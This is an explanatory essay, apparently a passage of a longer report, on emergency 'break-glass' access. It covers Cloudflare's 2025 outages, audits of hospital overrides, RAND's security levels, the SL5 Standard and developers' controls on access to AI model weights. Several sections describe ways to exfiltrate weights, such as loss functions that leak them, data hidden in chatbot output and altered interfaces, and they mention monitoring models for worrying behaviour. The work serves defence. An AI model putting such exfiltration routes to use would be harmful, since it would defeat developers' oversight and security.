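Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites and protects its internal systems with its own products. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare sends to all its servers, and the software that routes traffic crashed. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how the crash also disabled Access, the company's login product. Most people who tried to log in through Access failed until 13:05 UTC, about an hour and a half after the trouble began, when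 engineers switched Access to an older version of the routing software. Customers couldn't log in to their Cloudflare dashboards either, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which was also down.

People who had already logged in through Access kept their sessions. This complicates just-in-time elevation, because the short sessions that limit what a thief can do with a stolen token also leave fewer people logged in when the login system fails.

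A second outage on 5 December affected 28 percent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. In both outages, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed, and circular dependencies slowed the repair. In June, the emergency override for disconnecting Cloudflare's device software had also failed because it relied on the storage service that was down (Cloudflare, 2025).

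Cloudflare reported in May 2026 that it had finished revising its break-glass procedures, as it had promised. Previously, only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, which gave access to few tools. Cloudflare identified the tools its staff need to diagnose faults and change live systems, then built backup authorization for 18 key services. More than 200 people practised using the new routes on 7 April 2026.

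Barrett and colleagues differ from Cloudflare on one point by recommending that companies tightly restrict emergency access, generally to the team that keeps services running. Cloudflare's wider access makes it more likely that somebody can act during an outage, but it also gives an attacker more accounts to steal. A company can reduce this conflict by giving many people emergency access to diagnostic tools while letting only a few change systems.

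### Four designs

The table compares the main designs. The times are rough estimates.

| Design | What it depends on | Time to get access | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed permanent account with a hardware key | The provider's login service, a safe and a working computer | Minutes if the safe is nearby, otherwise hours | Full control, at any hour |
| Credentials split between holders | The same, plus enough holders | However long the last necessary holder takes | Nothing from one holder, full control from enough of them |
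| Self-approved grant for on-call staff | The normal login and elevation software | Seconds | The on-call role, from one engineer's account |
| Local access from a secured site | Doors, local equipment and people who can travel | Minutes to hours | Whatever the site's equipment can do, but only after getting inside |

Microsoft recommends keeping at least two emergency accounts that belong to no individual. Each one permanently holds the Global Administrator role and is exempt from access policies that could block its login. The accounts should use a different login method from the one administrators normally use, preferably a hardware key, and the organization should keep the keys in fireproof safes in separate places. Microsoft also advises testing the accounts at least every 90 days and changing a safe's combination when someone who knows it leaves. These accounts help when a company's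 own identity provider fails, but not when Entra, Microsoft's identity service, fails, because Entra still has to accept the login.

Splitting the credentials stops one person from opening the account alone. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends storing passwords in separate places that several people must open together. An organization could also lock a hardware key in a safe and give its PIN to someone who cannot open the safe. The guide recommends exempting at least one account from multifactor authentication, but Microsoft's main advice treats a second factor as mandatory, so an organization should test such an exemption before relying on it. Splitting credentials among more people also makes emergency access slower.

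Letting engineers approve their own emergency access solves only the problem of an unavailable approver. Cloudflare's break-glass procedures let certain people raise their own privileges in severe incidents. This is fast, but the company's 2025 outages exposed the difficulty of relying on it when the incident also affects the login system. Without a hardware key check at activation, an attacker who controls the on-call engineer's laptop could also declare an emergency.

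For local emergency access, Google uses what Barrett and colleagues call panic rooms. Google normally gives a computer no extra trust based on where it connects to the network. When the system that enforces this rule fails, staff can connect from a few rooms with additional physical security. A stolen password alone doesn't help a remote attacker. However, the doors need to open without the company network, because a badge reader that relies on a central server would repeat Facebook's problem.

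An organization probably needs two of these designs. Self-approval is the fastest and can be used when no approver is available, but it relies on the normal login. A sealed account or a secured room is slow to use but works when the login system fails.

### The dispute over sealed permanent accounts

Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025), in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, call emergency accounts with permanent rights "fundamentally flawed". They propose accounts that hold no privileges and can only request them. Several people would approve each request. Software would then activate the rights for a very short period, alert the security team and revoke the rights.

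They have a point by the measure used earlier, because two permanently active accounts add 2 × 8,760 = 17,520 privileged account-hours a year, more than twice the 8,320 hours of all the temporary grants for forty engineers. But the danger is smaller than this figure suggests. Nobody normally logs in to a sealed account, so it has no session token to steal, and it has no owner to trick with a false login page. An attacker would have to take the hardware key from the safe or take over the account of an administrator who can register a new one.

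Bistolfi and colleagues, who all work for or advise the vendor AlienGiraffe, also give a weak example. They cite the email breach that Microsoft discovered in January 2024, but those intruders used an old test account and application, not a sealed emergency account. The researchers are right that forgotten permanent access is dangerous, but regular testing and an alert at every login make it much harder to forget an account.

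The proposal also fails when an organization most needs emergency access, because even willing approvers can't activate anything if the approval service is down. Microsoft avoids this problem by telling customers to make the emergency role permanent instead of eligible. Cloudflare's backup authorization is a compromise. It uses a second approval system, which can still issue temporary rights if it shares nothing important with the first. But someone has to maintain that second system, and the organization still needs a way in when it breaks.

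Permanent rights are hard to avoid for the directory that controls everyone else's access. They are much harder to justify for each database or server, because staff can repair the directory first and then request ordinary grants. An organization could keep two sealed accounts for the directory. For most other emergencies, it could use the proposal from Bistolfi and colleagues, or Barrett and colleagues' similar idea of approving unusually broad access.

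### Why attackers look for the emergency route

RAND warns that organizations often neglect alternative login routes and protect them less well than the main one. One of its examples is routes for urgent access without proper authorization, which it says are common in code systems that normally require several people's approval. An attacker needs time to find such a route but may then be able to use it easily.

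Experts also told RAND that some people, such as operations engineers or members of a legal department, may have emergency access to every relevant encryption key. Some of them work in departments with little technical knowledge, which makes them easier to deceive. Their access can bypass several layers of defence at once. An organization that has protected its engineers' accounts should therefore check who else has emergency access, including for legal requests.

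RAND also warns that an attacker may disrupt a critical service so that staff bypass defences to restore it. It gives the example of staff connecting debugging equipment to an isolated system during an urgent repair. An attacker who causes an emergency avoids a long wait for a genuine one. If genuine emergencies happen at random twice a year on average, an attacker who stays in the network for ten days has only a 5 percent chance of encountering one.

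Krebs on Security (2025) reported that some Cloudflare customers temporarily routed their traffic around the company during its November outage to get their websites back. Security experts warned that this may have exposed organizations that relied on Cloudflare to block malicious traffic.

People repairing an outage often can't tell whether somebody caused it. Cloudflare's team first suspected a huge attack, partly because its status page, which was hosted elsewhere, coincidentally went down at the same time. The attacker RAND describes would benefit from the opposite mistake, treating an attack as an ordinary fault. It is safer to design emergency access so that it does limited harm even if an attacker caused the emergency.

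### An emergency design for model weights

Suppose an AI developer's chatbot goes down. Staff need to restart programs and redirect traffic, but they don't need to make a new copy of the model's weights. Even losing a data centre doesn't require a new copy if the developer already has an encrypted spare at another site. The developer can therefore allow emergency access for repairs without having an emergency procedure for copying the weights.

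The servers store the weights in encrypted form. A separate key service releases the decryption key only to a server that proves it is running approved software, so a program can restart and load the model without anyone seeing the key. The developer then sets these rules:

| Operation | Normal rule | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a program, redirect traffic or return to an earlier approved version | Safe proxy, with a colleague's approval for risky commands | The on-call engineer alone, or two people at a secured site |
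| Open a session on a server | A colleague approves, and the server erases the weights from memory first | Two people at a secured site, after the same erasure |
| Change which software may load the weights | Two reviewers and a 24-hour wait | No exception |
| Copy the weights to a new place | Several people approve, including a senior executive | No exception |

The last two rules follow RAND's advice. RAND suggests the 24-hour wait so that an attacker who controls several employees' computers can't propose and approve a malicious change overnight.

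If the chatbot fails at two in the morning and no approver answers, the engineer touches her hardware key and approves her own two-hour grant. The safe proxy accepts only the repair commands in the table's first row. A thief with control of her account and her hardware key could interrupt the service but couldn't use the proxy to read the weights. The developer must also remove versions with known security flaws from the approved list, or the thief could roll a server back to one and attack it.

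If the login system has failed, two people go to a secured room with a mechanical lock. One opens the safe that holds a hardware key, and the other knows the key's PIN. The proxy stores its own short list of emergency keys and the servers' IP addresses, so it works without the identity provider or DNS. The sealed accounts for the company directory have no control over the proxy or the key service, so someone who steals one can't use it to change the rules for emergency access.

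If the proxy has failed too, engineers can open a session directly on a server. The server first erases the weights from its memory and restarts in a repair mode, in which the key service does not release the key. Engineers can then repair the disk or network settings, but investigating a fault that appears only when the model is loaded requires a test server with a less valuable model.

A limit on outgoing data protects the weights if the erasure goes wrong. If a separate network device restricted the repair connection to one megabyte an hour, copying a terabyte of weights would take 114 years. A compressed or partial copy might still be useful, so RAND advises assuming that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller. Copying a tenth of a terabyte would still take more than 11 years.

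The same limit wouldn't work for the chatbot's answers. At one megabyte of text a second, the servers would send out a terabyte in less than 12 days, so malicious software could hide the weights in ordinary traffic. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether output limits are effective and practical. In this design, the answers are safe only if nobody can replace the approved software during an emergency.

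If the key service failed, servers that had already loaded the model would keep running, but any that restarted would stay offline. The developer should therefore run the service at several sites and use a separate key for the spare copy of the weights. Nobody should hold an emergency key. For the strictest protection, RAND rules out any alternative way to recover keys, so losing every copy of a key would mean losing the weights it protects.

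This design will sometimes keep the chatbot offline when a less secure one would not. If every approved version has the same fault, customers must wait at least a day for a new one. Executives will want an exception during the outage, so the developer has to accept the risk of longer outages beforehand and leave out any setting that would allow exceptions. RAND warns against a "force submit" feature that lets someone skip the second approval.

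## How emergency access is audited, and how often it is used

Nobody approves each use of break-glass access beforehand, so instead of preventing misuse, the organization relies on quickly finding out what the person did and holding them to account. This deters employees who expect colleagues to read the record, but it deters outside attackers much less, because they have no job to lose and may be gone before anyone looks.

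### Optimistic access control

*Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) gives an early formal account of optimistic systems, which allow questionable actions, still block dangerous ones, and leave the administrator to judge the allowed actions afterwards. In Povey's example, an employee with a deadline arrives early, finds that the printer's settings have changed and can't find the system administrator. Normally the employee wouldn't be allowed to edit those settings, but in this case a refusal means a missed deadline.

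Povey's rules require the system to identify the user, record each action in an append-only log, and allow only actions that can be reversed. The scheme assumes that people mostly behave well and seldom need the exception, and that an administrator can repair any damage. Povey thought it might suit health care, where time is short, but not accounting, where the risk of fraud is too high.

The assumption that harm can be repaired fails for disclosure, because nobody can take back a medical record that someone has read. Copying model weights could therefore never qualify as an emergency action under Povey's rules.

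Later designs add an override to role-based access control, in which people get permissions through their jobs. An ordinary rule permits or refuses a request. A break-glass rule can also return a refusal that the user may override by accepting certain obligations, for example:

> An on-call engineer may access a server for two hours without approval if she declares an emergency. The software must alert the security team and record the session. A reviewer must close the case within two working days.

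Software can enforce the alert and the recording by keeping the server closed until both have started, but it can't enforce the review this way because the review happens after the access ends. It could refuse the engineer's next override until someone has reviewed the last one, but that might block a repair during a second outage. Reporting an overdue review to the reviewer's manager is safer.

### One emergency from alert to repair

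Suppose the login system fails at two in the morning, and the engineer and a colleague log in to the sealed emergency account.

An alert should reach someone other than these two within seconds, over a channel that doesn't need the failed login system. In Australia's national health record, for example, every emergency use automatically notifies the agency that runs the system, according to Avant's *Are you using the My Health Record 'break glass' function appropriately?* At the AI developer, a security officer phones the engineer on a number already on file and checks that there really is an outage. If there isn't, the officer cuts the connection, because the later steps in the audit come too late to stop a thief.

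The session recording goes to a separate system that the emergency account can't alter. Barrett and colleagues warn against expecting much from it. An entry showing that somebody opened a session doesn't show what they did, and a knowledgeable insider can easily evade a log of typed commands. Even a full transcript can be hard to follow, because some programs redraw the whole screen and a reviewer has to replay the session. Records from a safe proxy are far more useful, since each entry records one complete operation.

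The engineer also has to give a reason. Google asks for a reference, such as a bug or customer case number, instead of free text. Software can then check, for instance, that the payment details a support worker opened belong to the customer who filed the case.

By the deadline, a reviewer compares the recording with the incident report and the servers' logs. The reviewer must establish whether the normal access route was down and whether each action was part of the repair.

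Staff should replace the emergency credentials sooner than that, ideally the same day. They change the PIN, end any open sessions and look for accounts or keys created during the repair. They should work through the emergency accounts one at a time, so that the company always has a working emergency route.

The case stays open until someone has dealt with whatever made the emergency access necessary, in this case the fault in the login system. If the engineer had used break-glass access because the safe proxy lacked a command, someone would need to add that command.

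### Choosing the reviewer

Reviewers of emergency access have to understand the work and be willing to find fault with it. Google splits the review between individual teams and a central group, according to Barrett and colleagues. Teams review their own emergency uses, for example at a weekly meeting about the last on-call shift. A teammate can notice that someone keeps using the emergency route to reach a resource they don't appear to need. The central group looks for outside attackers, who may do only one or two odd things in each team they compromise. It can also set tripwires that few employees know about.

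Team review works badly when the person who used emergency access leads the team. In that case, someone outside that person's chain of command should review the access, with an engineer from another team to explain the commands. If the head of security used the access, internal audit or a board committee could review it.

If the user runs the logging system, the reviewer needs a copy of the logs that other people control. The reviewer should also start from the original alert and the servers' records, never from a report the user prepared. Reviewers' own access can be temporary. At the University Hospital of North Norway, people who check the patient record logs get access to them for a set period, according to *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a report on four hospital trusts by Norway's national auditor, Riksrevisjonen.

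### What hospitals have measured

Hospitals have studied such overrides for two decades. Their figures test Povey's assumption that people will seldom need the exception.

| Setting | Sample | Use of the exception route | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, published 2006 | About 100,000 patient records | About half the records | Researchers judged it infeasible |
| Porto, 2009–2012 | 3,638 openings of genetic reports | 84% of openings | Not stated |
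| Buenos Aires, 2013–2014 | 20.5 million openings of patient records | 15% needed a stated reason | Not stated |
| Australia, March 2019 | All use of the national health record that month | About 0.1% of uses | The agency queried every emergency use, but some queries went unanswered |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because each system counts something different. In Buenos Aires, for example, staff had to give a reason whenever the hospital's rules didn't link them to the patient, even if there was no emergency.

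The Norwegian study, *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006), found that staff used the exception too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons recorded in it were uninformative. The rounded figure in the table comes from a later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, which appears to describe the same study and adds that about 45 percent of users had used the exception.

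From May 2009, a hospital in Porto showed a warning to anyone outside an approved group who tried to open a report containing genetic information, and required them to choose a reason before continuing. In *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues found that these outsiders abandoned 2,537 of their 5,608 attempts. Some may have closed the window and tried again, so this figure may overstate how much the warning deterred people. Outsiders made 84 percent of the successful openings both before and after the warning was introduced, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest that some of them should have been in the approved group from the start.

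Emergency use was rare in Australia, but most of it was unnecessary. Patients there can restrict access to their records, and the emergency function overrides those restrictions. The Australian National Audit Office found that only 8.2 percent of emergency uses involved a restricted record, so the rest had nothing to override. The auditors took this as a sign that staff needed training, and it isn't evidence that staff were snooping.

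Reviews were weak nearly everywhere. The Australian agency asked health providers to explain each use, but it had no procedure for handling the answers. Some answers pointed to possible breaches of the law, but the agency had referred none of them to the privacy regulator by the time of the audit.

That regulator later surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies that, according to the agency's logs, had used the function in 2022. In OAIC's *Handling of personal information* (2024), 65 percent of those who answered the question said they hadn't used it. Only 28 percent of respondents recorded each use, and fewer than 13 percent reviewed their access logs. Where providers kept records, all but one set appeared incomplete.

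The Norwegian auditors found that the University Hospital of North Norway had checked its logs 45 times in three years. Oslo's hospital trust had more than 100 million record lookups a year, and checking 1 percent of them at one minute each would occupy eight people full time. Bergen's trust reviewed its emergency log every month, which was feasible because that log covered only a small part of all access.

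### How far hospitals resemble technology companies

Denying a hospital doctor access to a patient's record can be fatal, and nobody can predict which record a doctor will need next. Server repairs are more predictable, and far fewer people do them. The forty engineers in the earlier example open 4,160 grants a year. Even if a tenth of these were emergency uses, the company could review all of them, since there would be only eight a week. If it instead checked one use in ten at random, someone who misused the access three times would have a 73 percent chance that none of those uses would be reviewed.

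Hospitals have one advantage over organizations that store model weights, because patients sometimes notice snooping and report it. St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim told the auditors that it had discovered snooping through specific suspicions and tips from patients.

Engineers in a hurry would probably look for the quickest way to give a reason for access, as hospital staff seem to. *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, a study in Buenos Aires by Noer Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, found that 52 percent of the reasons staff typed were nonsense or unclear acronyms. Staff typed reasons less often over the year, and Noer Alassia and colleagues suspect that many had switched to "patient under my care", which took only two clicks. The software at all four Norwegian trusts accepted any single character as a reason.

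### How emergency use becomes routine

Emergency access usually becomes routine because it is convenient. An engineer uses it once for a task that the normal tools don't cover. It works, nobody objects, and it is faster than requesting approval, so she uses it again and shows a colleague. Hospital medicine cabinets have the same problem. Nurses can override the pharmacist's check to get a drug quickly. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, links frequent overrides to queues, poor training and confusion about when they are allowed. One proposed remedy is for doctors to write prescriptions on time, so that nurses don't need the override.

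The reasons people give for using emergency access can reveal gaps in the normal access rules. At a hospital in Buenos Aires, nutrition staff, referrals and billing accounted for 43 percent of the typed reasons. The hospital had overlooked these kinds of work and planned to add the newly found cases to its normal rules.

Several measures help to reveal overuse:

| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
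| Emergency uses per month, as a share of all grants | A rise without more outages |
| Uses while the normal route was working | More than a few |
| Repeated reasons | The same person gives the same reason each time |
| Time from use to completed review | Reviews regularly miss the deadline |
| Share of reviews that find a fault | None for years, or many |

A raw monthly count of emergency access can mislead. Australia's count rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, but during that time the country began creating records for everyone who didn't opt out. A user who keeps giving the same reason is better evidence of a problem. One of Porto's heaviest users overrode the restriction 131 times in four years and always claimed to belong to the approved group. That person was either misusing the system or missing from the list, and a reviewer could have found out which after the first few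 uses.

Reviews that find no misuse are weak evidence that there was none. If 30 reviews in a row find nothing, the true rate of misuse could still be almost 10 percent, because at that rate 30 clean reviews in a row would happen about one time in 20. This calculation assumes that reviewers catch every case of misuse.

### Drills

Barrett and colleagues recommend that the teams responsible for live services test the emergency route regularly. A drill should cover the audit as well as the login. Suppose opening the safe, logging in with the key, sending the alert, recording the session and passing the case to a reviewer each independently work 95 percent of the time. All five then work together only 77 percent of the time. If a company tests every 90 days, a fault that appears at a random moment goes unnoticed for 45 days on average, unless a real emergency exposes it first.

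The company can make the drill realistic by blocking the normal login for a small test group and asking its members to repair a spare server. They may discover that the instructions are stored behind the blocked login, or that the only person who knows the PIN has left. The drill should continue until staff have replaced the credentials and confirmed that the old ones no longer work.

A second kind of drill tests detection. With a senior manager's permission, a tester uses the emergency account without warning the security team and opens a decoy file unrelated to any incident. The company measures how long someone takes to call and whether the reviewer later notices the file. It should leave drills out of its monthly count of emergency uses. The security team must treat every alert as real until it has confirmed otherwise, because an attacker who learns the schedule could strike on the day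 of a drill.

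## How AI developers control access to model weights

An AI developer can forbid staff from copying its model weights in an emergency because nobody needs a new copy to repair a chatbot. Everyday research is harder to restrict because some researchers work with a model's weights all day. If they had to request access every two hours, their colleagues would soon approve every request without reviewing it.

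RAND's 2024 study proposed that most staff use the weights through an interface that makes copying difficult, and that only a limited number get more direct access. Later proposals build on this idea. Anthropic and OpenAI have published more about who approves access than about their interfaces.

### Who needs the weights

During training, a program repeatedly tests the model on examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. It also regularly saves copies of the weights so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. Engineers start the job and watch its progress, but they seldom need to see the weights. Other tasks vary in how much they expose the weights.

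| Task | What reads the weights | What staff usually need |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The training program | Error rates and logs |
| Serving customers | The program that answers users | The speed and health of the servers |
| Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) | The training program | A way to submit examples and see the results |
| Debugging | The program with the fault, or a tool for inspecting it | Sometimes the weights themselves |
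| Interpretability research (studying how a model works inside) | The researcher's own tools | The model's internal values, and often the weights |

Programs do most of the reading of model weights, so anyone who can change those programs may be able to copy the weights. Someone who submits code to a training job, for example, can add a line that copies them, and the job's permissions will usually allow it. Those permissions last as long as the job, which may be months. For training and serving, reviewing code therefore matters more than limiting logins.

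RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a model's architecture (the design of its network), which an engineer can remember. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to research methods. It recommends dividing knowledge of these methods among groups and telling each group only what it needs, because the methods leak more easily than weights. A developer with perfect control of its weights could still lose the knowledge a rival needs to train a similar model.

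### Why grants alone fit research poorly

Suppose 200 researchers use the weights throughout an eight-hour day. If each access grant lasts two hours, they file 800 requests a day. At two minutes per request, approvers would spend a combined total of almost 27 hours a day reading them, and researchers would nearly always give some version of "continuing yesterday's experiment" as the reason.

Day-long grants would cut the number to 200, but all 200 accounts would have access throughout the working day, when an attacker who has compromised a researcher's laptop can most easily act unnoticed. Even a two-hour grant is long enough to copy the raw file.

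Restricted interfaces address both problems. Suppose 150 of the researchers can do their work through an interface that never reveals the weights, 40 need a more flexible environment twice a week, and 10 need raw access once a day. If only the last two groups need grants, they file 130 requests a week instead of 4,000. Approvers could then spend half an hour on an unusual request and ask the researcher why the ordinary interface wasn't enough.

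The other 150 would still need permission to use their interface, and the developer should still log what they do. But they wouldn't need a colleague's consent for every experiment, because they could take away only the results.

### Interfaces that resist copying

RAND describes three ways to control access to model weights. In the most restrictive, staff can call only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For a chatbot, the function takes text and returns text. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two functions for trusted researchers. One runs an input through the model and returns the final layer's output. The other takes correction signals, called gradients, at the final layer and carries them back through the model to the input.

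Such a function is easy to get wrong. If it returned a single weight per call, a program that called it a million times a second could copy a trillion weights in less than 12 days. RAND also warns against letting engineers run the model with any loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors) they like, because an engineer could write one whose score reveals the weights. Even a function that returns only text leaks some information about the model, because a thief can train a copy on the answers. RAND therefore also wants developers to watch for unusual volumes or patterns of queries.

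Researchers who need more freedom could run any code on a server that holds the weights but lets very little data out. This suits experiments that end in a few numbers better than it suits interpretability research. If a model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, recording them all takes 2 megabytes per token. A 500-token text would then use up the one gigabyte a month that RAND suggests allowing each researcher. The researcher would have to analyse the numbers on the server and take away only a chart or a summary.

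For the most flexible work, engineers could handle the weights freely in a room with an isolated network, where security staff stop anyone from taking electronic devices in or out. This relies on people being unable to carry much data in their heads or on paper. RAND considers it promising but expensive and hard to expand.

Much of the popular software for debugging and interpretability gives its user the full weights, so it meets none of these conditions. A developer that wants restricted interfaces must rebuild those tools or move the work into the isolated room. This is a large job, and the developer must finish it before it can remove raw access without stopping the research.

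### RAND's five security levels

RAND's interfaces are part of a scheme of five security levels that RAND drew up after interviewing more than 30 experts. Each level keeps the measures from the levels below and adds measures against a more capable class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it aims to stop | Main rule on access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of employees have access, and a log records which account used it |
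| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Staff need a hardware key, and the weights stay on servers |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Nobody has persistent access, and everyone uses a restricted interface |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Changes to the interface's code wait at least 24 hours |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The weights stay on an isolated network, except for serving customers |

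At level 2, the whole development team can have access to the weights, and researchers can make further copies on other internal servers, but level 3 allows neither. RAND's limits are 100 people for the server with restricted output, 50 for the isolated room and 20 for copying the weights. It gives no calculation for these numbers. Some of its experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to around the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. RAND points out that better interfaces make this disagreement less important.

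If each account has an independent 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is 18 percent with 20 accounts and 63 percent with 100. Even a developer that keeps to the caps should expect to have an account stolen within a few years, so the interface has to protect the weights from someone using a stolen account. The isolated room gives the best protection against this because the thief would also have to get into the building.

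Level 3's ban on persistent access is weaker than zero standing privilege. RAND's examples of how to avoid persistent access include reading code through a web page instead of keeping a local copy, and renewing permissions periodically. A researcher who renewed a permission every three months could have access all year and arguably satisfy the rule. Other parts of level 3 are stricter, requiring security staff to review sensitive actions before they happen and at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code.

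RAND calls for several people, including an executive such as the head of information security, to approve any copying of the full weights. Its wording appears to let one approval cover a fixed number of copies. A developer that releases 12 models a year and serves each from 30 sites could therefore have the executive approve a list of sites for each release, which takes 12 decisions a year. Approving each copy separately would take 360, and an executive who approves a copy almost every day is unlikely to examine each one.

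Restricted interfaces are a weak point because anyone who can change their code can turn them into tools for copying the weights. RAND's Level 4 therefore requires a delay of at least 24 hours before such changes take effect, but the delay only helps if someone reviews them in that time. An attacker who proposes a change on Friday evening could get it through on Saturday evening, so a developer would do better to count working days. Level 4 also requires requests to pass through specialized hardware that can't run arbitrary code, because RAND doesn't trust ordinary software at critical points.

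RAND offered the levels as a rough guide, but other organizations now use them as a benchmark. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template policy from a nonprofit that tests AI models, requires security that meets the level 3 goal before a developer builds a model with certain dangerous capabilities. A developer could use that wording without adopting any of the caps, because the goal is to stop most attackers and the caps are only one way to do that.

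### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns level 5 into specific requirements. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort to enable developers to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

The draft requires two authorized people to approve critical operations on the weights, and each developer decides which operations count as critical. At least one approver must be a custodian, someone with the highest of five staff clearances. Custodians go through the most thorough background checks, which the developer repeats every 13 months, and accept intensive monitoring and restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. Requiring a custodian is stricter than letting any colleague approve, but it also makes custodians clear targets for bribery or threats.

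A developer may enforce the rule with split keys or approval software. The draft treats these as alternatives, although split keys are much harder for an administrator to bypass.

Programs that read the weights directly must run inside isolated areas called Weight Enclaves. This includes programs for training, serving, fine-tuning and interpretability research. Staff must test and sign all code before it enters an enclave, and nobody may write and run code interactively there.

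The ban on interactive coding would probably change research more than the second approval would. Interpretability researchers often make a small change, look at the result and decide what to try next. If testing and signing took half a day, 20 such steps would take ten working days instead of an afternoon. The draft allows quicker experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, including ones that AI models write and run, but these would not have direct access to the protected weights.

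Signing each program doesn't fully protect the weights either. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could get the weights out by combining individually authorized operations, and that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. One approach they consider promising is to run only programs the developer has verified to be safe both alone and in combination.

The draft would also make it harder to train one model across several sites. Each enclave must be in a single building, and any transfer above its data limit must use encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across distant sites may be infeasible under this rule. They speculate that sites could instead exchange training updates once a day on physical media.

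The isolated network is for developing and training a model and using it internally. Its design doesn't cover serving the same model to millions of customers over the internet. RAND also concluded that serving a model at level 5 needs more research.

The draft's acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and Google DeepMind's former CISO, but contributing doesn't mean that they endorse it or that their companies will adopt it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading developers does not reach level 5. The institute, which houses the project, thinks developers will probably not reach that level before AI can automate AI research unless they change course.

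### What developers say they do

Anthropic introduced stricter protections with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), any employee who wants access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The access ends automatically after a limited period.

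The words "at the time of the request" mean that a manager cannot approve a whole team once a year. The rule was incomplete when it started, and Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work still to do. In its announcement of the protections, Anthropic also said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders, whom its standard does not cover.

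To tighten control over code that could expose weights, Anthropic also began requiring signed changes to repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, with additional reviews for some of them. In a later risk report, Anthropic says that people review code before it enters shared codebases and that a Claude model also checks proposed changes. The reviewed code includes the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. Anthropic does not say in the report whether the remaining research code can access the weights.

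Anthropic's newest statement is the October 2026 edition of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. In May, Anthropic (2026) doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much the security would reduce productivity. It had not concentrated on matching physical security, but it had begun putting some of the necessary controls into production. It also planned to run inference systems, which answer users' requests, in isolated environments soon.

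Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. These records would show what researchers did with their access, which a record of access grants does not.

Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Thiergart and colleagues designed the SL5 Standard for that situation, but their task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. A developer may therefore have a model that needs level 5 protection a year or more before it can protect the model at that level.

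OpenAI's AccessManager, which the company described in 2024, uses the same basic system, in which access requires approval and then expires. At both companies, this system would work better alongside interfaces that reduce the number of requests needing approval.

### The dispute over Anthropic's own standard

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), posted in November on LessWrong, the online forum Habryka runs, argued that the company was breaking its own policy. Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against most attempts to steal its weights, and it listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers. But the weights are also held in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka reasoned that an espionage team at one of these companies, with a senior executive's support, could get almost unlimited physical access to the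 machines and extract the weights. Anthropic's approval rule would not stop the team, because they could take the weights without requesting access.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies the same protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, argued that the policy didn't cover this threat, because a May 2025 update had excluded "sophisticated insiders". The policy defines these as insiders who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights.

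Much of the argument was then about who counts as an insider. Karnofsky thought the word could include people at partner companies and cited a broad definition from CISA. Everyone Habryka had asked took it to mean Anthropic's own staff. Habryka estimated that the broad reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, while readers would have expected it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorized access. Karnofsky later clarified that the standard covered partner employees who can reach the machines but aren't authorized to access the weights, and believed that Anthropic was well protected against them.

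The wording of the policy favours Habryka's reading, because the definition of insiders is a footnote to the words "internal employees". Whether there was a violation depends on whether a partner's team could extract the weights. Amazon's Nitro servers have no staff login, but that alone doesn't stop someone from tampering with the hardware. RAND wrote in 2024 that the protected computing modes on AI chips did not defend against physical attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues report that chip vendors still leave such attacks out of the threats they design for.

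However, a theft like this would need backing from senior people and would cause a huge scandal if it came out. Habryka estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and did not call Anthropic's choice especially reckless. The stronger criticism is that the policy did not make clear whom it protected against. Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording.

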